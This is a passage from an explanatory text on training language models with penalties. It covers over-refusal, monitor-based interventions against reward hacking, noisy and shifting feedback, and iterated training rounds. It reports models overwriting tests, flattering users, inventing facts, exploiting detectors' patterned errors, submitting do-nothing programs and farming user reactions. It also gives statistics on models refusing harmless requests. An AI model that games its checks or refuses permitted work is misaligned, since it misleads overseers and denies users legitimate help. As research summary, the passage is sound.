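Refusing is also a way to abstain. If the training prompts are all harmful, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, and nothing in the reward discourages it from refusing harmless requests.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a severe case of over-refusal. Training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests lowered its rate of unsafe responses across a wider range of topics from 26% to 0.1%. But its refusal rate on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, rose from 2% to 74%. The model was trained on refusals it had generated itself, without negative rewards, so the experiment demonstrates the danger of one-sided training data. A developer who used penalties with the same prompts would have the same reason to worry.

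*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful prompts. For example, a request for help with a fraudulent letter to a bank contains an ordinary request for a letter to a bank, and the model can learn to associate the ordinary part with refusing. Adding harmless examples from a general-purpose dataset did not prevent this, and one Llama 2 model still refused many more harmless requests afterwards. Harmless examples built from the same phrases as the harmful prompts worked much better, and the model still became safer.

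In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to give wrong refusals a lower reward. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) adds harmless prompts and rewards the model for giving a useful answer that agrees with its own reasoning about whether the request is safe. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that scoring only the final answer was not enough for ambiguous requests. Its method also trains the model to reason through a risky-looking request before answering safely, since a model that stops reasoning at the first sign of danger may miss the harmless interpretation. Like Cursor's fix for the broken tool calls, both methods remove an easy way for the model to avoid penalties.

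Safety training doesn't always make a model refuse more harmless requests. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), Mistral-7B refused 1.33% of 913 harmless but difficult prompts before the paper's safety method was applied and 1.86% afterwards, a difference of about five prompts. The test counted only answers that opened like a standard refusal, so it may have missed other refusals. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmful and harmless instructions for a care robot. On average they refused 11.9% of the harmless ones. Of the 72 models, 44 refused fewer than 10%, though Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. How often a model refused harmless instructions had no significant correlation with how often it carried out harmful ones. Comparing finished models doesn't show how penalties changed any one of them, but it does show that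 a safe model need not refuse many harmless requests.

### Penalties from an automatic detector

People can't check every output in a large training run, so developers often rely on software to recognise bad behaviour and penalise it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied how well this works. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on three tasks, each with a flaw in its reward. They ran every experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

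In the coding task, the model could get the full reward by overwriting the tests for its program. In the medical task, it received a reward of 1 for matching a doctor's answer to a patient's question, and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with a diagnosis the patient had suggested. In the biography task, the reward gave detail twice the weight of accuracy, and the model learned to add invented facts.

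The medical reward is a variation on the abstention threshold. Agreeing with the patient earns at least 0.5 whether or not the patient is right, so contradicting the patient has a higher expected reward only if the model is more than 50% likely to be correct. At the start, the model answered only about a quarter of the standard training questions correctly. Wong and colleagues call flattery a suboptimal strategy because a correct answer earns more, but flattery had the higher expected reward for a model that usually didn't know the correct answer.

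The experiments tested two kinds of detector. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, and a judge is a larger language model that reads the output and scores it. In the basic version of the coding task, a flagged output lost 3 points, the same number a correct program earned. Most runs still ended with more exploits than correct solutions.

### Random errors and patterned errors

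Inaccuracy alone didn't explain the failure. Wong and colleagues built artificial detectors by adding random errors to the true labels. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these did at least as well as real detectors that were equally or more accurate before training. When errors are random, every exploit has the same chance of being penalised, however the model changes its output. The real detectors' errors followed patterns, which a model can learn to use to keep penalised behaviour from being detected.

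Accuracy measured before training was therefore a poor guide to choosing a detector. A judge based on GLM 5.1 was right on 85.2% of sample outputs, and one based on Qwen3 235B was right on 85.7%. Yet the model trained with the GLM judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, while the model trained with the Qwen judge solved 12.7%. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training.

If a detector's errors are random, the outcome depends on the expected rewards. A program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, and loses 3 if the detector flags it. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, an exploit has an expected reward of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success has a higher expected reward, 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, even with the occasional false penalty. At 70% accuracy, the expected reward is 1.4 for the exploit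 and 0.65 for the honest attempt. The 70% detector thus left a clear incentive to cheat, and matching the real detectors was a low bar.

More generally, if honest attempts succeed with probability $s$, the two options are worth the same when the detector's accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

A model that solves 20% of its problems needs a detector that is right more than 90% of the time. If it solves 49%, a little over 75% is enough.

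Easier problems should make reward hacking easier to detect, and Wong and colleagues found that they also reduced it when there was no detector. Without monitoring, every run on the hardest problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Training for twice as long made almost no difference, so the easier problems did not merely delay hacking.

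Without a detector, an exploit always earns the full reward, so expected reward can't explain this part of the result. But in GRPO, an exploit's advantage also depends on the other outputs in its group. One exploit among 16 outputs has an advantage of about 1.7 if three of the others are correct and 0.9 if eight are. Correct answers raise the group's average reward, so training reinforces the exploit less.

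### How heavy the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues set the largest penalty in the coding task at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct program. They also compared all-or-nothing penalties with penalties that grow with the detector's score. When penalties were small or infrequent, the model still learned to exploit the tests, because the exploit was worth more than an honest attempt. Heavier and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better, but they also made the detector's score a larger part of what the model was learning to improve.

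In 40% of runs with graded penalties at the highest weight, the model ended up producing only wrong answers. Many of these were short programs that ran without errors but made no attempt at the task. Across the whole study, this happened in only 12 of 670 runs.

The abstention threshold explains why it happened at that setting. A graded penalty takes something away from almost every output, including honest ones. If honest attempts lose $f$ points on average and a program that does nothing loses none, an attempt pays only when

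$$p > \frac{f}{3}$$

At the highest weight, the average penalty at the start of training was close to 3, the full reward for a correct program. An honest attempt had to succeed almost every time to be worth making, but the model solved about one problem in five.

GRPO then reinforces the first output that avoids the penalty, however poor it is. Suppose 15 of 16 outputs are failed attempts that compile but lose 2 points, for a reward of −1.5 each, and the last is a trivial program that earns 0.5. The mean reward is −1.375, so before normalisation the trivial program has an advantage of +1.875 and each failed attempt has −0.125. The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards writing trivial programs instead of attempting the task.

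### Dropping flagged outputs

Instead of penalising flagged outputs, developers can leave them out of the update. Wong and colleagues excluded them from both the group's average and the policy gradient, keeping only the KL penalty on their tokens. The model then gets less information about what the detector flags, so it is under less pressure to adapt to the detector. The drawbacks are that the batch is smaller and the update contains no signal that the flagged behaviour was bad.

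When the detector was a probe, dropping flagged outputs stopped the model from adapting to it during training, but some runs still exploited the tests in ways the probe had missed from the start. When the detector was a judge, dropping flagged outputs worked no better than penalising them. Even with perfect labels, four of ten runs ended in hacking.

The definition of an exploit partly caused that last result. It covered only programs that overwrote the tests and passed with a wrong solution. A program that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the training data and earned full reward. Training therefore kept rewarding test overwriting, while the harmful cases contributed nothing to training. A penalty would have discouraged them and similar outputs. This design also treats a detected exploit more favourably than an honest failure, because the failure keeps its negative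 advantage. Cursor's discarded tool calls were likewise treated more favourably than failed attempts.

### Improved designs

Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned to the medical and biography tasks. They replaced some hard problems with easier ones and lowered the detectors' thresholds to flag more outputs. They also used a more capable judge and dropped outputs flagged by the probe instead of penalising them. The table compares the results with training that used no detector; changes in hacking are in percentage points.

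| Task and detector | Basic design | Improved design | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction in hacking | −22.4 | −1.2 points |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 | None |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 | Total score 1.36 instead of 1.46 |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 | Total score 1.25 instead of 1.46 |

In the medical task, both improved designs reduced flattery to the level of a model trained without the flaw in the reward. The design that used the probe did so even though the probe was a weak detector. At its new threshold, the probe flagged 75% of the bad answers in a validation set, but also 48% of the good ones. The design dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, so the false alarms reduced the amount of training data but hardly hurt performance. A penalty would have discouraged many good answers.

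The biography probe was less successful. It detected 68% of the invented biographies in the data used to set its threshold, but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking increased during training. Switching to easier subjects and dropping the flagged outputs made its results slightly worse, so these changes don't always help.

The improved judge eliminated the invented biographies. The model trained with it had a lower total score than the unmonitored model, but this is misleading because the unmonitored model had earned its 1.46 largely through false detail. A better measure is the share of factual claims that agreed with Wikipedia, which was 23% before training, 11% after training without a detector and 32% after training with the improved judge. Training without a detector, but with a reward that gave detail and accuracy equal weight, raised the share to 49%, so fixing the reward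 improved accuracy more than adding the detector did.

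## What happens when penalties are wrong or users' standards shift

A programmer may reject a good suggestion because they are busy (a false penalty), or accept a faulty one because they don't notice the bug (a missed fault). Let $h$ be the share of bad outputs that users penalise, and $f$ the share of good outputs that they penalise. Perfect feedback has $h = 100\%$ and $f = 0$. If users reacted without looking at the output, $h$ and $f$ would be equal.

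### When most penalties are wrong

Suppose users penalise 90% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 outputs from each of two models.

| | 5% of outputs are bad | 1% of outputs are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on bad outputs | 45 of 50 | 9 of 10 |
| Penalties on good outputs | 95 of 950 | 99 of 990 |
| Share of penalties that hit good outputs | 68% | 92% |

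As a model improves, a growing share of its penalties are wrong, even if users are as reliable as before, because it gives them more good outputs to penalise by mistake. Automatic checks have the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit which found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by checkers were correct.

Training can still improve the model when some penalties are wrong, because a bad output is much more likely to be penalised than a good one. Suppose a penalty is a reward of −1 and no penalty is 0, and that 10% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones are penalised. If 5% of outputs are bad, the average reward is −0.14. An output's advantage is its reward minus this average, so good outputs have an average advantage of +0.04 and bad ones −0.76. Of every ten good outputs, one is wrongly penalised and has an advantage of −0.86,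 but the other nine have +0.14 each, which outweighs it.

### Rate or fate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, developed this argument into a theory of GRPO. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a bad answer to a certain prompt. If there is one kind of good answer and one kind of bad answer, $p$ changes with each update at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{h-f}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

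where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Subtracting the group's mean cancels whatever penalties good and bad answers have in common, which leaves the gap $h-f$. One factor of $p(1-p)$ comes from the policy gradient and the other from the softmax function, so learning is slow when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

The sign of $h-f$ decides the outcome because every other factor on the right is positive. If $h$ exceeds $f$, bad answers become less likely and eventually disappear. If the two are equal, the model drifts without a consistent direction. If $f$ is larger, bad answers eventually replace good ones. As long as $h$ exceeds $f$, errors in the feedback change the rate of learning but not its eventual result. When $h-f$ is 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many updates as with perfect feedback.

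The theory makes strong assumptions:

- Errors are random, so all good answers to a prompt run the same risk of a false penalty, and all bad answers have the same chance of escaping.
- Updates are small, use fresh answers and follow the average over unlimited samples.
- Each kind of answer has its own logit, which rules out the damage that penalties can do to similar answers through shared weights.
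- There is no KL penalty.
- The model already gives a good answer at least occasionally.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the test results. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Bad programs penalised ($h$) | Good programs penalised ($f$) | $h-f$ | Accuracy after training |
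|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 40% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. Training stopped after 1,410 updates, when the noisy runs were still behind, so the results don't show that noisy feedback eventually leads to the same accuracy.

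The two runs with a gap of 0.3 differ because $\sigma$ differs. For a model that is right 13% of the time, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 when all the errors are false penalties and 0.44 when they are all missed faults. By the formula, learning therefore starts about 2.3 times as fast with false penalties as with missed faults. Rad and colleagues warn developers that missed faults are especially dangerous, but their model failed most problems at the start. For a model that is right 95% of the time, $\sigma$ is 0.45 with false penalties and 0.12 with missed faults, so false penalties would slow learning more in a deployed model that usually does well.

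False penalties also make the last mistakes harder to remove. In the theory, the probability of a bad answer eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$ if there are any false penalties and $1/t^2$ if there are none, where $t$ is the total number of updates. Halving a small error rate therefore takes twice as many total updates with false penalties, but only about 1.4 times as many without them.

With a KL penalty, reward errors also change the eventual result. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, correct rewards cut the odds of the bad output to 14% of their value in the reference model. If $h$ is 90% and $f$ is 10%, good and bad outputs earn 0.9 and 0.1 on average instead of 1 and 0. The odds then fall only to $e^{-0.8/0.5}$, or about 20%, and further training doesn't close the gap. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that a model trained using GRPO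 with a KL penalty and random reward errors still ends up better than the reference, but strictly worse than it would have been with correct rewards.

### Errors that cluster on one topic

In the theory, $h$ must exceed $f$ for each prompt, so training can make the model worse on one topic even when the average rates look good. Suppose that users dislike the right answer on 5% of requests, where they penalise 60% of good answers but only 30% of bad ones. On all other requests, the rates are the usual 10% and 90%. If bad answers are equally common on both kinds of request, users penalise 12.5% of good answers and 87% of bad ones overall, but training still favours bad answers on the 5% of requests where the right answer is unwelcome.

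*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at Meta to predict which chatbot answers users would like. The model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals. Using a safety classifier to remove the misleading training examples barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

False penalties do less harm when they are random than when they share a topic or style. If a random one lowers the probability of a good answer, rewards for similar answers raise it again. When false penalties share a topic or style, their effects accumulate, and the model learns to avoid whatever they have in common. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

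Even a cluster of errors can do little harm if the affected questions are similar to the rest. In a study summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed every reward on 40% of the mathematics questions, so that wrong answers were rewarded and right ones were not. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. The reversed questions alone should have taught the model to fail, but they were the same kind of question as the other 60%, so what it learned from the majority presumably carried over.

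Missed faults that follow a pattern are more dangerous, as with the detectors that models learned to evade. Egashira and colleagues, also cited in the review, made a checker accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A different trigger, which worked only half the time, had too little effect on the reward for the model to exploit it.

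### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows $h$ and $f$, it can adjust the rewards to be right on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give a formula. Let $r$ be 0 for a penalised output and 1 for any other. In the notation used here, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{r-(1-h)}{h-f}$$

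With $h$ at 90% and $f$ at 10%, an unpenalised output gets 1.125 and a penalised one gets −0.125. Good outputs go unpenalised 90% of the time, so they average 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1. Bad outputs average 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0, and both averages match those under perfect feedback.

The correction becomes noisy when $h$ and $f$ are close. When $h$ is 60% and $f$ is 50%, the corrected rewards are +6 and −4, so each mistaken reaction has a large effect. A small error in estimating either rate also changes these rewards substantially.

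A second version avoids the division and needs only $f$. It multiplies the gradient by $-(1-f)$ for each penalised output and by $f$ for each other output. If $f$ is 10%, the weights are −0.9 and +0.1. The weights average zero for good outputs and $-(h-f)$ for bad ones, so the expected update still points in the right direction.

The first correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another. GRPO's normalisation would cancel both steps if a developer applied the correction first, so Cai and colleagues pass the corrected values directly to the later part of the update. Random errors shrink the average update without changing its direction, so in theory the correction mainly helps by restoring the reward's strength relative to the KL penalty. Some of the measured gain may also come from scaling GRPO's advantages differently.

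Cai and colleagues tested the second version on real errors, using a rule-based mathematics checker that often rejects right answers in an unfamiliar format. They estimated $f$ during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. Across four models, the correction raised average accuracy on six tests by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over the uncorrected checker. El Mansouri and colleagues, who estimated the error rates of existing reward models, report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

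The gain from correction was much larger in an artificial test where false penalties depended on the format of the answer. The checker penalised 80% of wrong answers, but it also penalised 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Without correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though the checker penalised wrong answers more often than right ones in every format ($h > f$). The two corrections raised accuracy to 31.2% and 31.9%. The random-error theory doesn't cover errors that depend on format, so when they occur, $h > f$ doesn't guarantee that training will improve accuracy.

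A company that learns from its users could estimate both rates by having experts label a random sample of outputs and comparing the labels with users' reactions. But a single pair of rates would not reflect how users' errors differ on the unwelcome topic in the example above. The company would need separate estimates wherever users' errors differ, and it may not know where they do.

### How much error training tolerates

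Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter. Plesner and colleagues tested their effect on programming problems in a 2026 paper, *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*. According to Gupta and Joshi, Plesner's team reversed the rewards for every answer in up to 15% of the answer groups, and the best validation reward stayed within two points of training without errors. Reversing the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered it more, by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

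Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that some of the evidence that models tolerate wrong rewards came from data that included correct answers labelled as wrong. Earlier researchers had trained a model on mathematics problems whose reference answers were all supposed to be wrong, and it did almost as well as when trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these reference answers, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated, by hand and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the software hadn't recognised a right answer in a different format. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro and another AI judge, they excluded 16.4% of the data.

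They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 problems that remained. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of tests than it did after training on correct answers, and did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in the required box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong reference answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

Errors made by people had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from a public dataset for turning questions into database queries. They corrected the mistakes and trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on each version. The models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate. The correction that needs only $f$ did not reliably help with these errors, and it also failed on the mathematics problems, where the researchers supplied the true error rates.

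These errors were harmful because they were systematic. If the reference answer is wrong, every right answer to that question is wrongly penalised. The mathematics labels were also mistakes the model already tended to make, so training rewarded it for repeating them. Its entropy was 9% lower than with correct labels, and its average reward during training was 149% higher, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going unusually well.

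Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of error. Random errors mainly slow training down. Errors tied to particular questions, which the model can't exploit for reward, reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm. Faults missed in a regular pattern can stop progress or cause a collapse, even if they are rare at first.

This account of the published experiments is convincing, and "destructive" is too strong for low error rates. Getting a tenth of the labels wrong lowered the score by 1.5 points, and even the model trained entirely on wrong labels was more accurate on a single attempt than before training. But tolerance for wrong labels varies by model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although the theory predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model,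 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics problems.

The review also mostly leaves out rewards based on people's preferences, so applying its conclusions to users takes some extrapolation. Users' mistakes are unlikely to be random and will be more common where quality is hard to see or a correct answer is disappointing. Their error rates can also change as the model changes. Most published error rates come from fixed collections of answers, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring errors on the outputs of the model being trained, at both the start and end of training.

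### Training on heart reactions

The Meta study shows what can happen when users' feedback is real but covers only part of what makes an answer good. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. Penalising every answer without a heart would produce a very large number of false penalties. If nearly all the answers were good, $f$ would be about 99.9%, and $h$ could be at most 100%.

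Han and colleagues dealt with this by training a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of which had Love reactions, to predict the chance of a Love reaction. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live tests. However, the reward model appeared to be poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

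They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with this score alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and they trained it on the one selected by score. This method reinforces the selected answers but doesn't directly penalise the others, so it is evidence about users' reactions as a training signal, not about penalties.

| | No weight on Love | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
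|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The 28% increase is statistically significant but amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The answers became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat.

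The model had also learned to earn hearts without giving better answers. People often use a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on the score asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and when a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye after every message. These hearts counted as an improvement in the A/B test. The problem was visible only in the other scores and in a manual reading of the answers.

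### Users become harder to please

Feedback can also change when the model doesn't. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare language models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Many of the models were fixed versions, so visitors compared the same pairs repeatedly.

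The study covers 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on 2,231 unchanged pairs. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad". Within the same pair, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Only fourteen pairs received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters' choices between the two answers were more stable than their use of "both are bad". In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had no trend, while "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month. That share had fallen in the first months of the data, when there were few votes on a small set of early models.

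Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model in which a voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below a personal threshold. Raising the threshold increases rejections but needn't change which answer is better. Harder prompts, a change in how a company runs its model or a website redesign could also increase them, so the researchers tested these explanations separately.

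| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Easy English prompts, one turn only | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Only between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise in standards appears in every comparison. Individual voters became harsher, and later newcomers arrived with higher standards than earlier ones. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison did not make a voter's next verdict harsher, which suggests that standards rise through longer experience. The models on the site improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, but the share of all votes that were "both are bad" was 19.4%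 at the start and 20.6% at the end.

The evidence that people changed is strong, but the reason is less certain. Voters may demand more, or they may notice more flaws. The data contain no prompts or answers, so the tests of whether questions became harder rely on labels for topic and difficulty. The study identifies voters by network address, which several people can share. Its data end in August 2024, and visitors to a site for comparing models may not be typical users.

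### Correcting with a frozen reference

Because the trend was similar across models, Chen and colleagues could measure it on some models and remove it from others. For each of 18 models with many votes, they used pairs that did not include the model to estimate how harsh voters were each month, then subtracted that estimate from the votes on the model's own pairs. Before the correction, the models' average rise was 1.40 points a month, and 17 of the 18 had a significant rise. Anyone who tracked them separately would have concluded that 17 unchanged models were getting worse. The correction reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

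Users may penalise an answer that they accepted a year earlier, so a dataset that pools absolute verdicts from both years contains two standards. Comparing answers from the same period largely avoids this problem, because subtracting the period's average score removes any shift that affects all the answers equally.

Cursor's Tab model is more exposed to shifts in users' standards because showing nothing earns 0 whatever those standards are. With Jain's simplified rewards, a suggestion is worth its acceptance rate minus 0.25 on average. Suppose users accept a suggestion 27% of the time. It is worth +0.02, and Tab learns to show it. If users become more demanding and accept the same suggestion in the same code only 24% of the time, it is worth −0.01, and Tab learns to withhold it.

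Cursor has not reported such a shift, and the Arena study did not cover code suggestions. The example shows only that a small change in standards can reverse the direction of training when a reward is close to its threshold. A three-point shift would take less than two months at the pace seen in Arena.

To detect such a shift, Cursor could keep showing suggestions from an old, frozen version of Tab to a small share of users. If acceptance of the old version's suggestions also fell by three points in comparable situations, the likely cause would be a change in users' standards. Cursor could then add the three points back and keep the old standard. But it might not want to, because users who have come to expect better suggestions may prefer no suggestion to one of the old quality. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results against both a fixed standard and the current one.

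## How changes build up over successive training rounds

The prompts, grader and goal usually stay fixed during one long training run, but they can all change over successive rounds. The outputs in each round come from the last released model, so users react to habits that earlier rounds gave it. Users may also have become harder to please, as visitors to Chatbot Arena did, and the company may have new goals.

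*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta chat model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, Meta gathered conversations with the new version and asked annotators to judge a sample. The questions changed as the product gained features and new faults appeared, but annotators were always asked whether an answer was an unjustified refusal and whether it repeated a stock phrase. Meta also experimented with thumbs-down ratings, but in the end the only user signals it relied on to choose training examples were thumbs-up ratings and whether people carried on chatting.

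Developers also differ in what they carry from one round to the next. Some continue training from the latest weights, as in *DRIFT* (2025), a method for learning from dissatisfied users. Others keep the accumulated data but retrain an older model. Meta's process starts from the original Llama 3.1 checkpoint, so mainly data and reward models carry over between versions.

### Success removes its own evidence

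Suppose graders check 1,000 outputs a round. A fault that appears in 10% of outputs gives them about 100 examples to penalise. Once training has cut the rate to 0.1%, they will find one example on average, and there is a 37% chance that they will find none.

The pressure on the fault weakens too as the fault becomes rarer. This is easiest to see in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of outputs with the fault. In Rad and colleagues' theory of GRPO, if the division by the rewards' standard deviation is left out, penalties lower the log-odds at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$. That product is 0.09 when 10% of outputs have the fault and about 0.001 when 0.1% do, so the pressure is 90 times weaker. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the difference to a factor of about nine, but only if the feedback is perfect.

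A fault can settle at a low rate instead of disappearing. Suppose penalties lower its log-odds by 1 per round when it appears in 10% of outputs, and this effect is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fault rate. If another part of training raises the log-odds by 0.05 per round, the two effects balance when $p(1-p)$ is 0.0045, which is a fault rate of about 0.45%. If the developer then drops the penalty because the problem looks solved, the other part of training will raise the fault rate again.

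A fault's return is easy to miss. If its rate triples from 0.1% to 0.3%, graders who check 1,000 responses per round can expect to find three examples instead of one. But they would find three or more in 8% of rounds even if the rate had stayed at 0.1%, and they would still find at most one in 20% of rounds at 0.3%.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) measured how often the reward signal vanishes in an ordinary GRPO run on mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. Early in training, 53.6% of steps had groups in which every answer earned the same reward, and by the end 61.8% did. The answers in such a group may be all correct or all wrong, so these figures don't reflect success alone. In either case, only the KL penalty still acts on that prompt, and if its reference is the original model, it pulls the policy back towards the old fault.

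Preference pairs provide little information about a trait that almost all or almost no answers have. The chance that exactly one of two sampled answers has the trait is $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when half of all answers have it but 0.2% when either 0.1% or 99.9% do. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a case near the upper extreme, involving a bias that training from preferences had amplified. In each of five rounds, the researchers added comparisons of the best model's answers to the dataset, trained a new reward model and restarted the policy from the initial model. Once nearly every answer was biased, both answers in most new pairs had the bias, so those pairs did not train the reward model to favour it further. The amplification slowed in the fourth round and nearly stopped in the fifth. The same lack of contrast would make it hard to train the bias away with such pairs, and reducing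 the bias also lowered response quality somewhat.

### Small steps in the same direction

A side effect can grow even if no single round changes it much. Suppose 2% of answers contain an unnecessary apology, and each round raises the log-odds of such an apology by 0.2.

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the apology | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.3% | 13% | 53% |

In a sample of 1,000 answers, the first round adds about four apologies, too few to distinguish from chance. At Cursor's pace of five hours per round, ten rounds would take about two days.

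The steps add up this way only if they are in the same direction. If each round were equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds by 0.2, the typical change after ten rounds would be about 0.6, which would raise a 2% probability to 3.7% or lower it to 1.1%. A random error in one round's feedback is therefore less worrying than a slight bias that every round repeats.

Limiting the KL divergence between successive versions doesn't prevent changes from accumulating. If we consider only whether an answer contains the apology, each version's KL divergence from the previous one is at most 0.0022 over the ten rounds. The tenth version's divergence from the original is 0.142, about 65 times as large. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in log-odds, so ten equal steps in one direction produce much more than ten times the KL divergence of one step.

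Whether changes can keep building up depends on which model the KL penalty uses as its reference. Suppose answers with the apology earn 0.1 more reward on average, and the penalty's strength $\beta$ is 0.5. Training then settles with the apology's log-odds $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ higher than in the reference model. If the original model remains the reference, the apology stays at 2.4% however many rounds follow. If the developer makes each new version the reference for the next round, the log-odds can rise by another 0.2 every time.

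There are still good reasons to move the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss in a long training run, until the model hardly changes. To prevent this, the paper proposes periodically replacing the reference with a recent snapshot of the model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives this a theoretical basis. A strong penalty towards a fixed model limits improvement, while a weak one lets the policy lose good answers that the base model could give. With periodic resets, the policy can keep those answers and still reach the best possible reward, provided each stage of training solves its own optimisation problem accurately enough.

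Resets also let penalties further reduce the odds of a bad output. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, a bad output kept 14% of its original odds. One reset and another full stage of training would reduce that to about 2%. But the theory's guarantee concerns answers that are good according to the reward, so it doesn't protect against a side effect that the reward slightly favours.

### Carrying a model over or starting again

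Before ChatGPT existed, developers using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) were already collecting new feedback regularly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating Anthropic's reward models and policies with new human judgements about once a week. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) says that Bai and colleagues restarted the policy from the same supervised model each time.

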